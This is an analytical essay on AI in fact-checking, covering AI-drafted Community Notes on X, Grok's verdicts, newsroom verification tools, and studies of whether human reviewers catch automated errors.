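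Raters may also be better than Grok at noticing missing context. Wack and Warren looked at posts that Grok had called true but a published note had flagged as misleading. In 37.4% of cases, the note added context or corrected a detail without disputing the main claim. In those cases, Grok had apparently assessed the post's literal claim, while the raters had approved a note about the impression the post gave.

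Unlike editors, raters don't have to open the sources, and a note can reach the public with about ten ratings. If the note is wrong, no rater has to explain why or publish a correction. Raters of an ordinary note also can't fix one bad sentence in an otherwise good draft. X has been testing a feature closer to editing, called Collaborative Notes. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) describes how a language model drafts a note when an experienced contributor asks for one, and can then revise it using ratings and written suggestions.

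Waiting for agreement also takes time, though showing no note is better than showing a wrong one. Only 3.3% of the posts that Wack and Warren studied had a published note, and the median published note appeared 7.3 hours after someone first asked Grok. Contributors also wrote 2,981 notes confirming that a post was accurate, but X doesn't display such notes to the public. *Needs More Ratings* (2026), a November paper that proposes changing how X selects notes, cites research showing that 91% of posts with at least one proposed note never display any.

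AI writers may also make raters less useful as a check. X's program, the Community Writer, uses a version of Grok that X trained on the kinds of notes people had found helpful. Another model predicts whether raters will like each draft, and a third deletes submitted notes that seem likely to fail, sometimes after three ratings. This saves volunteers a lot of work. But as a program gets better at predicting what raters approve of, their approval becomes weaker evidence that a note is true. Miller and colleagues report no independent test of the notes' accuracy.

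This matters more as AI writes a larger share of the notes. CJR put that share at 5 to 10% of the notes visible each day in autumn 2025. Indicator, a news site, put it at about 18% in early January 2026. By June, the Community Writer alone was producing 52% of the notes shown to the public. On 42% of posts with a published note, no human had proposed one.

The systems also depend on one another. Grok cited a Community Note about the airport video, the Community Writer runs on versions of Grok, and 2.6% of the human notes in Li and Bakker's study linked to Grok. An error could therefore pass from one system to another and appear to have independent support. Human raters are the main protection against this, and they may be losing interest. Indicator describes a study by Zhou and Hou in which requests for notes, new notes, contributors and ratings all fell below their expected levels in the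 three months after Grok's launch.

### What fact-checkers think of AI note writers

For *Fact-checking at a crossroads*, Bozkurt, Mosleh and Margetts (2026) interviewed 29 fact-checkers from International Fact-Checking Network member organisations that work in 41 countries. Most were open to Community Notes in principle, but one called it "a good idea that has been badly implemented", and others complained about slow publication, partisan contributors and anonymous authors. The fact-checkers thought it suited simple corrections, such as an old photograph presented as new, and that professionals should handle complicated, disputed or dangerous claims.

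They had similar views on AI note writers. Many already used AI in their own work and thought it could draft notes, summarise evidence and find existing fact-checks. But they worried about invented sources, bias and a poor understanding of local politics and language. Many didn't want AI to publish notes without human oversight. Bozkurt and colleagues propose a system in which AI sorts claims and sends the difficult ones to professionals.

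The interviews took place between May and September 2025, when AI had barely started writing notes, so the fact-checkers' concerns were mostly predictions. The No Kings note and the airport video support the concern about factual errors. The concern about bias looks weaker, at least for American politics, because raters on both sides preferred Li and Bakker's AI notes. The fact-checkers also have a financial interest in the matter, since Meta has already replaced its professional fact-checking programme in the United States with community notes.

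Some people close to the fact-checking profession have been willing to experiment with automated fact-checks when raters make the final decision. Poynter's *Watching a bot attempt to fact-check* lets the public watch an AI note writer work.

### Why platforms publish what fact-checkers won't

The fact-checkers' codes don't bind platforms, which also offer a different service. Fact-checkers choose which claims to check and mostly look for false ones. Wack and Warren calculate that only 8% of the verdicts in Altuncu and colleagues' dataset are "true". Grok answers whatever people ask, and 51.4% of its clear verdicts on posts were "true". Fact-checkers can't tell someone within a minute whether a post is real, so without Grok that person would usually get no answer.

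Errors also harm a platform less than they harm a fact-checking organisation. Many of Grok's replies reach only a small audience, according to research by Bobek and colleagues that Wack and Warren cite. People use X for many reasons besides fact-checking, so a wrong verdict is unlikely to drive them away, whereas a fact-checking organisation has little else to offer.

Delay is probably a bigger obstacle to human review than cost. If an editor spent ten minutes on each of the 1,671,841 requests, the work would take about 279,000 hours and require roughly 240 full-time staff over the eight months. A large technology company could pay for that, though hardly any fact-checking organisation could. But answers would no longer arrive in a minute, and speed is much of what users want.

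X could still have people review the few posts that attract the most questions. An editor could have checked the airport video once, and Grok could have repeated the editor's answer to all 353 requests.

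## Automated verifiers as tools inside the newsroom

Inside a newsroom, a fact-checker can reject an automated verdict before anyone else sees it. A mistake the fact-checker catches wastes some working time, while the same mistake on X would be a public accusation. The evidence also matters more than the label. A journalist who disagrees with "half true" can still use the sources behind it, and can explain a partial truth in a paragraph without any label. Nakov and colleagues relied on these advantages when they suggested using verifiers as internal tools. But a fact-checker can only keep a mistake from being published if they notice it.

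### What newsrooms use

Of the 141 organisations in the International Fact-Checking Network's survey, 137 answered the questions about AI. In 2025, 53.3% of those 137 had built AI tools into their work, and another 27.7% had tested tools without adopting them. The share that used no AI fell from 20% to 5.1% in a year. Research and information gathering was the most common use (77.4%), followed by translation (55.5%), producing images, video or audio (37.2%) and writing or editing (30.7%).

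The survey had no separate category for verdicts, so "research" could mean anything from a better search engine to a full verifier. The most common barriers were ethical or editorial concerns (54%), cost (48.9%), a lack of reliable tools (44.5%) and poor support for languages other than English (36.5%).

Full Fact has some of the best-documented tools. Its software processes more than 300,000 sentences a day from news sites, broadcasts and social media, according to Nyariki (2025) in *The UK's fact-checkers are sending their AI to help Americans cover elections*. A language model labels each claim by type and discards predictions, which nobody can check yet. Full Fact says this cuts hundreds of thousands of sentences to tens of thousands. The newsletter News Machines describes a further stage, added in May 2025, in which keyword lists sort the claims by topic and a model ranks them by how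 many people they affect and how specific and measurable they are. Journalists get the ranked lists each morning.

Other software looks for repeats of claims that someone has already checked. It compares about 10 million pairs of sentences a day and finds only dozens of genuine matches. When matches are this rare, even a tiny error rate can produce more false matches than genuine ones. If the program found 50 genuine matches and wrongly matched one pair in 100,000, it would also produce about 100 false ones. A fact-checker could dismiss those fairly quickly, but a bot that replied to every match would be wrong about two-thirds of the time.

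Full Fact's *How AI can help fact checkers* explains that staff ask language models questions whose answers are in the text itself, such as who is claiming what or whether two claims mean the same thing. They never ask whether a claim is true, because they think no model can answer that reliably. This policy is stricter than the advice in the 2021 survey, and probably too strict for clear-cut claims, on which the best verifiers now make few mistakes when given the evidence. It also means that Full Fact's experience is mainly evidence that AI helps fact-checkers find claims, and much weaker evidence that verifiers are useful as internal tools.

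Few organisations have measured what their tools achieve. In *Fact-Checking Automation*, Larraz, Salaverría and Serrano-Puche (2024) studied Full Fact and the Duke Reporters' Lab and found few numbers on how automation affects daily work. Full Fact detected around 100 checkable claims a day before 2019 and could later review about 100,000 a day, with software doing nearly all of the reviewing. Its 15 full-time journalists typically write 1,000 words per fact-check, so they fact-check almost none of those claims.

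Individual successes are easier to find. For example, the ranking tool picked out a misreported study of prostate cancer. Full Fact contacted the study's author, who corrected the report and alerted the newspaper. The newspaper then issued a correction. Full Fact also introduced its tools to 25 Arabic-speaking organisations, and users published more than 200 fact-checks of claims they had found with the tools, though they might have found some of those claims without them.

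*The New York Times* has built tools for searching documents. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *New York Times folds newsroom AI agents into one tool*, reports that more than 100 of its journalists put about 4,500 questions to a tool for the Epstein files between February and mid-June. These figures suggest that reporters found it useful, but they don't measure how often its answers were right. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025) warns that models may make confident claims that go beyond their sources. Such a claim can cite a genuine document, so a reviewer has to read the document to notice the exaggeration.

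Rappler's chatbot Rai answers the public directly. After it called Gemma Mendoza a widow, her team improved how it distinguishes people with similar names and added clearer links to sources, Nyariki reports. The team also tries to keep it from giving uncertain answers. Mendoza reviews every response, but probably after the user has read it, since the chat is live. In that case, she can correct mistakes but not prevent them, and Rai is still fully automated, even though the chat room is small enough for one person to monitor.

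### One claim, from broadcast to article

The 2021 television claim that 90% of people in hospital with COVID were unvaccinated shows what a fact-checker can add to automated tools. Monitoring software could now transcribe the programme and put the claim near the top of the morning's list of claims to check, because it is specific and affects many people. Matching software might find an older fact-check, but the real figure changed over time, so the journalist would have to check the date.

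A verifier could then retrieve the official data, report that the real figure was about 36%, and label the claim refuted. The fact-checker would check that the table covered the right place and period, and ask the programme where its number came from. The number might have been right for an earlier month, or only for intensive care, in which case the fact-checker would change the article but keep the label.

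She would also have to consider how readers will interpret the correction. If 36% of patients were unvaccinated, then 64% were vaccinated, and some readers will conclude that the vaccines don't work. A verdict that said only "refuted: the figure is 36%" would therefore be accurate but misleading. Suppose that 90% of adults had been vaccinated. Of every 100 patients, 64 would come from that 90% and 36 from the remaining 10%, so an unvaccinated adult would be about five times as likely to be in hospital as a vaccinated one. The fact-checker can explain this in two sentences and add that the advice to get vaccinated was sound.

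After a colleague has edited the article, the organisation can publish it and add it to the matching database. The software can then alert staff when someone repeats the 90% figure.

### What fact-checkers want from a verifier

Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein (2025) interviewed ten fact-checkers and investigative journalists from five continents for *Show Me the Work*, asking what they would need from automated tools. The interviews took place in June and July 2024. Each lasted about an hour and used a claim the participant had recently worked on.

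The fact-checkers were sceptical of automated verdicts. They worried about bias, invented facts and a lack of nuance, and thought the task was too complex for software. A Polish fact-checker doubted that anyone could reliably code a concept as difficult as truth. Another said a tool that called claims true or false without explaining why would be a form of censorship.

Above all, the fact-checkers wanted to retrace the program's work. An explanation should list what the program searched for, which sources it checked and why it chose them, and point to the exact passage or video frame behind the verdict. The fact-checkers preferred primary sources, such as court documents and official data, while many verifiers rely on news articles or Wikipedia. One journalist recalled a tool whose makers explained it with a 20-page academic paper on deep learning. She would rather have been told that it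 had searched someone's tweets from the past year and narrowed them down by keyword.

Confidence scores didn't help fact-checkers much. One participant asked what 65 meant compared with 74. Another wanted to know the reason for the doubt, such as key data coming from a scientist who had often had to retract papers. Fact-checkers also want to know what the program couldn't find, so they can ask an official or an expert.

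*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes CLUE, which finds passages where the sources agree or conflict and explains how this agreement or conflict affects the model's certainty. People generally preferred CLUE's explanations to those from an ordinary prompt.

Ten interviews can't establish how common these views are, and the tools have improved since 2024. But the request for traceable evidence still applies, because signatories must give readers enough detail to repeat a check, and a verdict alone doesn't provide that.

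The participants already used automated verdicts for one task, detecting AI-generated images and video. Several ran the same file through more than one detector because they didn't fully trust any of them. An Indian fact-checker said he might be 50% sure that something was AI-generated and become more confident when a tool agreed. That is reasonable if the tool is accurate, but he would presumably also become more confident when the tool agreed with him and was wrong.

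### Do reviewers catch mistakes?

An early experiment had discouraging results. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) had 80 crowdworkers each judge 20 claims that other people had written to be hard to verify. Some participants saw only the claims, some also saw passages from Wikipedia, and some saw a verdict and explanation from ChatGPT.

| What people saw | Accuracy | When ChatGPT was right | When ChatGPT was wrong | Minutes per claim |
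|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 59% | 61% | 49% | – |
| Wikipedia passages | 73% | 79% | 54% | 2.53 |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% | 1.01 |

People who reviewed ChatGPT's verdicts were slightly less accurate than ChatGPT itself, which was right 78% of the time. On 100 such claims, they would have corrected about eight of ChatGPT's 22 mistakes and added about ten of their own. They spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones. In another version, participants saw ChatGPT's arguments for both sides, which made them less likely to repeat its mistakes but no more accurate overall than people who read the passages.

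That model is long out of date. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, ran a much larger series of experiments at Google DeepMind, using sentences written by its Gemini model. An AI verifier judged 87.7% of 1,918 sentences correctly, compared with 75.1% for individual crowdworkers. On the 280 sentences where the verifier was least confident, it was right 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for people.

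The researchers then tested different kinds of help on those 280 sentences. In this round, people were right 69.3% of the time without help and 73.3% of the time with search results and quoted evidence. Versions that also included the AI's reasoning or verdict did not significantly improve accuracy. People who saw the AI's evidence, reasoning and verdict were right 86% of the time when the AI was right, but did significantly worse than unaided people when it was wrong. Evidence alone helped when the AI was right and did not reduce accuracy when it was wrong.

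In the best combination, several people judged each of the 280 doubtful sentences with evidence provided, their majority answer was final, and the AI's verdict stood for the rest. This was 91.3% accurate, better than people or the AI alone. But the reported percentages imply that about 125 of the AI's roughly 236 mistakes were on sentences where it was more confident, which nobody would have reviewed. About one in 13 of the unreviewed verdicts was wrong, far too many for a fact-checker to publish.

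Practice made the crowdworkers more accurate, but AI could still mislead them. In a later round, they judged 82.7% of the full set correctly without help. Evidence no longer improved their results on the difficult sentences, and seeing the AI's full output made them significantly worse. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) also found that experience did little to prevent over-reliance. On science questions, people who regularly used AI to check facts had an over-reliance rate of 30.1%, compared with 29.9% for those who had used it only occasionally.

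In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) tested ordinary explanations and ones produced with CLUE on 208 crowdworkers, who could also open two source documents for each claim. Participants found the documents the most useful part, whatever explanation they saw, but used them less when the AI provided a written explanation.

In this study's first trial sessions, the researchers asked people whether a claim was true, and people often read the evidence and ignored the AI. To draw attention to the AI, the researchers changed the choice to "Use AI Prediction" or "Do more research". Only a few people took part in these sessions, but their behavior suggests a simple safeguard for newsrooms. An editor could ask a reviewer for her own verdict instead of asking her to approve the software's.

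*Beyond AI advice* (2026) supports a similar approach, since it found that combining separate judgements from people and AI was more accurate than giving people the AI's advice. A fact-checker could reach her own verdict first, compare it with the software's, and take any disagreement to an editor. This would probably catch more errors but also use up much of the time the software was meant to save.

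There is little evidence about professionals. In their interview study, Warren and colleagues noted that researchers had tested explanations almost entirely on laypeople. In the one exception they cite, written explanations helped laypeople, but not journalists, recognise false information. This research doesn't show how often journalists accept wrong verdicts. Professionals probably catch more mistakes than crowdworkers, because they know the subject, can take longer and have a reputation to lose, but nobody knows how many more, which is a serious gap in the case for assisted verification.

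### Is the time saved lost again in checking?

The crowdworkers who read ChatGPT's explanations took less than half as long as those who read the passages, but they saved that time by not reading the evidence, which a fact-checker has to read.

Suppose a fact-check takes H hours by hand and reviewing the software's draft takes R hours. If a share q of the drafts are so bad that the fact-checker has to start again, the average time with the software is

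R + qH

Using automated drafts saves time only if the review time R is less than (1 − q)H, where q is the share of drafts that are useless and H is the time a fact-check takes without the software. If a fact-check takes five hours, a review takes an hour and a half, and one draft in five is useless, the average is two and a half hours, or half the original time. But if a check takes 20 minutes, a review takes 15 minutes, and three drafts in ten are useless, the average is 21 minutes, so the software doesn't save time.

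Software saves the most time when an answer is hard to find but easy to check. Full Fact's prototype Raphael looks for harmful health claims in videos and links to the moment when each one occurs. When it found vaccine misinformation in a two-hour podcast, fact-checkers could go straight to those sections. They might still miss claims that the software had not flagged. Missing context is much harder to review, because a fact-checker has to repeat much of the research to be sure that a draft omits nothing important.

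New tools also take time to learn. Kate Wilkinson of Full Fact told Larraz and colleagues that it is hard to persuade busy journalists to try something that may slow them down at first.

### Caulfield's 82 photographs

In *Manual fact-checking is over*, Mike Caulfield (2026), who draws on eight years of building automated fact-checkers, says he thinks the software is already good enough to replace manual fact-checking. In November, he ran his latest agent on 82 photographs from X and left it to work overnight. It was just finishing the next morning.

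One picture supposedly showed Justin Bieber and Selena Gomez as children, buying a video game in 2004. The agent identified Xbox copies of the game on the shelf behind them and found an announcement that the Xbox edition would reach North American shops in June 2005. It also found a 2011 interview in which Gomez said she had known Bieber for about two years. For a picture of the wrestler John Cena in a red dress, the agent found the original photograph, taken on a film set. Both images show Cena holding the same paper, with the same truck and white car behind him.

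Caulfield argues that the agent saves hours and finds details that even an experienced fact-checker would struggle to spot. He predicts that by mid-2027 every fact-checker will be supervising "a largely batched, AI-driven process", and he expects the profession to thrive.

His examples are good evidence for assisted verification. Few people would think to look up the release date of an Xbox game, but anyone can confirm it in a minute. If most of the 82 checks were like this, reviewing them would take far less time than doing them by hand.

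However, Caulfield was testing his own system, chose which results to show, and gave no error rate. He had already tuned the agent on a couple of hundred examples. Photographs also suit this kind of work because there is often an original to compare them with. A reviewer can't check a politician's choice of baseline that way, so confirming it takes longer. Caulfield writes that the agent's work "requires human validation".

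His forecast, taken literally, is probably wrong. One in seven organisations in the International Fact-Checking Network's survey had a 2025 budget of $20,000 or less, and many work in languages that current tools handle badly. Only 5.8% expected AI to take the lead within three years, though respondents answered in February 2026, and Caulfield's results might change some minds. The forecast is more plausible for well-funded teams that mainly check viral images.

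### When approval becomes a formality

If fact-checkers do supervise batches, the time they spend on each item matters. Reviewing 82 checks at ten minutes each takes nearly 14 hours. At one minute each, it takes less than an hour and a half, but a minute is rarely enough to read the sources. If a verifier produced 1,000 verdicts a day, a single editor working eight hours would have about 29 seconds for each, and the work would effectively be fully automated.

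A newsroom can test whether human review is working by adding verdicts known to be wrong to a batch and counting how many the reviewer catches. This is a better test than the time she spends on each verdict, because no exact number of seconds marks the point where review stops working. If she catches 16 out of 20, the review is effective, but if she catches only two, the organisation is relying almost entirely on the software.

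In the earlier example of a verifier that was right 99% of the time, an editor who caught four in five errors and approved every correct verdict added $40 of value per verdict. In Si and colleagues' study, crowdworkers overruled ChatGPT on 35% of its wrong answers and 13% of its right ones. A reviewer who did the same would add less than $5 per verdict.

A very accurate verifier may also make reviewers less careful. If one verdict in 100 is wrong and a reviewer reads 50 a day, she will come across a mistake only about every other day, and she may understandably stop looking closely.

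Some news sites already publish without human approval. Kahn (2026) reports in *Inside the rise of AI-native newsrooms run by autonomous agents* that a database lists about 30 newsrooms built around AI, though editors at some of them still review every story. At Redazione Zero, an Italian site, AI agents select and write the news, and separate AI verifiers block a story if they find a problem. The publisher, Emilio Salmeri, sets the rules but doesn't approve individual stories.

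RuntimeWire, an American site, is a mixed case. Its founder, Ryan Merket, gave the system a transcript from a security conference and decided that it contained news. The first version of the story appeared about six minutes later. Merket puts his own name on every story, and both men accept responsibility for mistakes. Someone harmed by an error therefore has a person to complain to, but this doesn't prevent the error.

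Redazione Zero also bans crime and court reporting and strictly limits health coverage. In break-even terms, Salmeri avoids subjects where a mistake would do the most harm. A fact-checking organisation would find this harder, because health rumours are among the most valuable claims to check.

### What could go unreviewed

Monitoring and alerts publish nothing, so nobody has to approve each alert before it reaches a fact-checker. Among public verdicts, those on exact repeats of already checked claims are the best candidates for automation. Full Fact's *Annual Review 2025* calls false claims that keep coming back "zombie" claims. If an editor has approved a fact-check of an image, software can attach that fact-check to identical copies with little risk, as long as it is still up to date and the caption makes the same claim.

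Paraphrases are riskier. One of Full Fact's zombie claims gives the number of cases on the NHS waiting list as the number of people. Because one patient can be waiting for several treatments, a correct figure for cases may be wrong for people. A program that did not distinguish the two would attach a correction to an accurate statement about cases.

The Duke Reporters' Lab had a similar problem with Squash, because politicians often used almost the same words to say something slightly different. Its team decided to call the matches "related" fact-checks. An unreviewed bot could do the same and offer a link without a verdict, though some readers would still assume the linked verdict applied to the new claim.

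Software could also publish the result of a watermark test, as long as it claimed no more than the test showed. Caulfield's agent couldn't read SynthID, a hidden watermark in some AI-generated images, so he added that check by hand for a picture of John F. Kennedy having a back brace fastened. The test showed that the picture had been made or edited with AI, but not which part of it was affected. An automatic label could safely have read "made or edited with AI", but "false" might have led people to think Kennedy didn't wear a brace, when he did.

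Even for these tasks, an editor should check a random sample of the labels. If 1% of the labels were wrong, a sample of 300 would have about a 5% chance of containing no errors. Finding no errors in a sample of that size is therefore fairly good evidence that the error rate is below 1%, at least until the software or the kind of claim changes.
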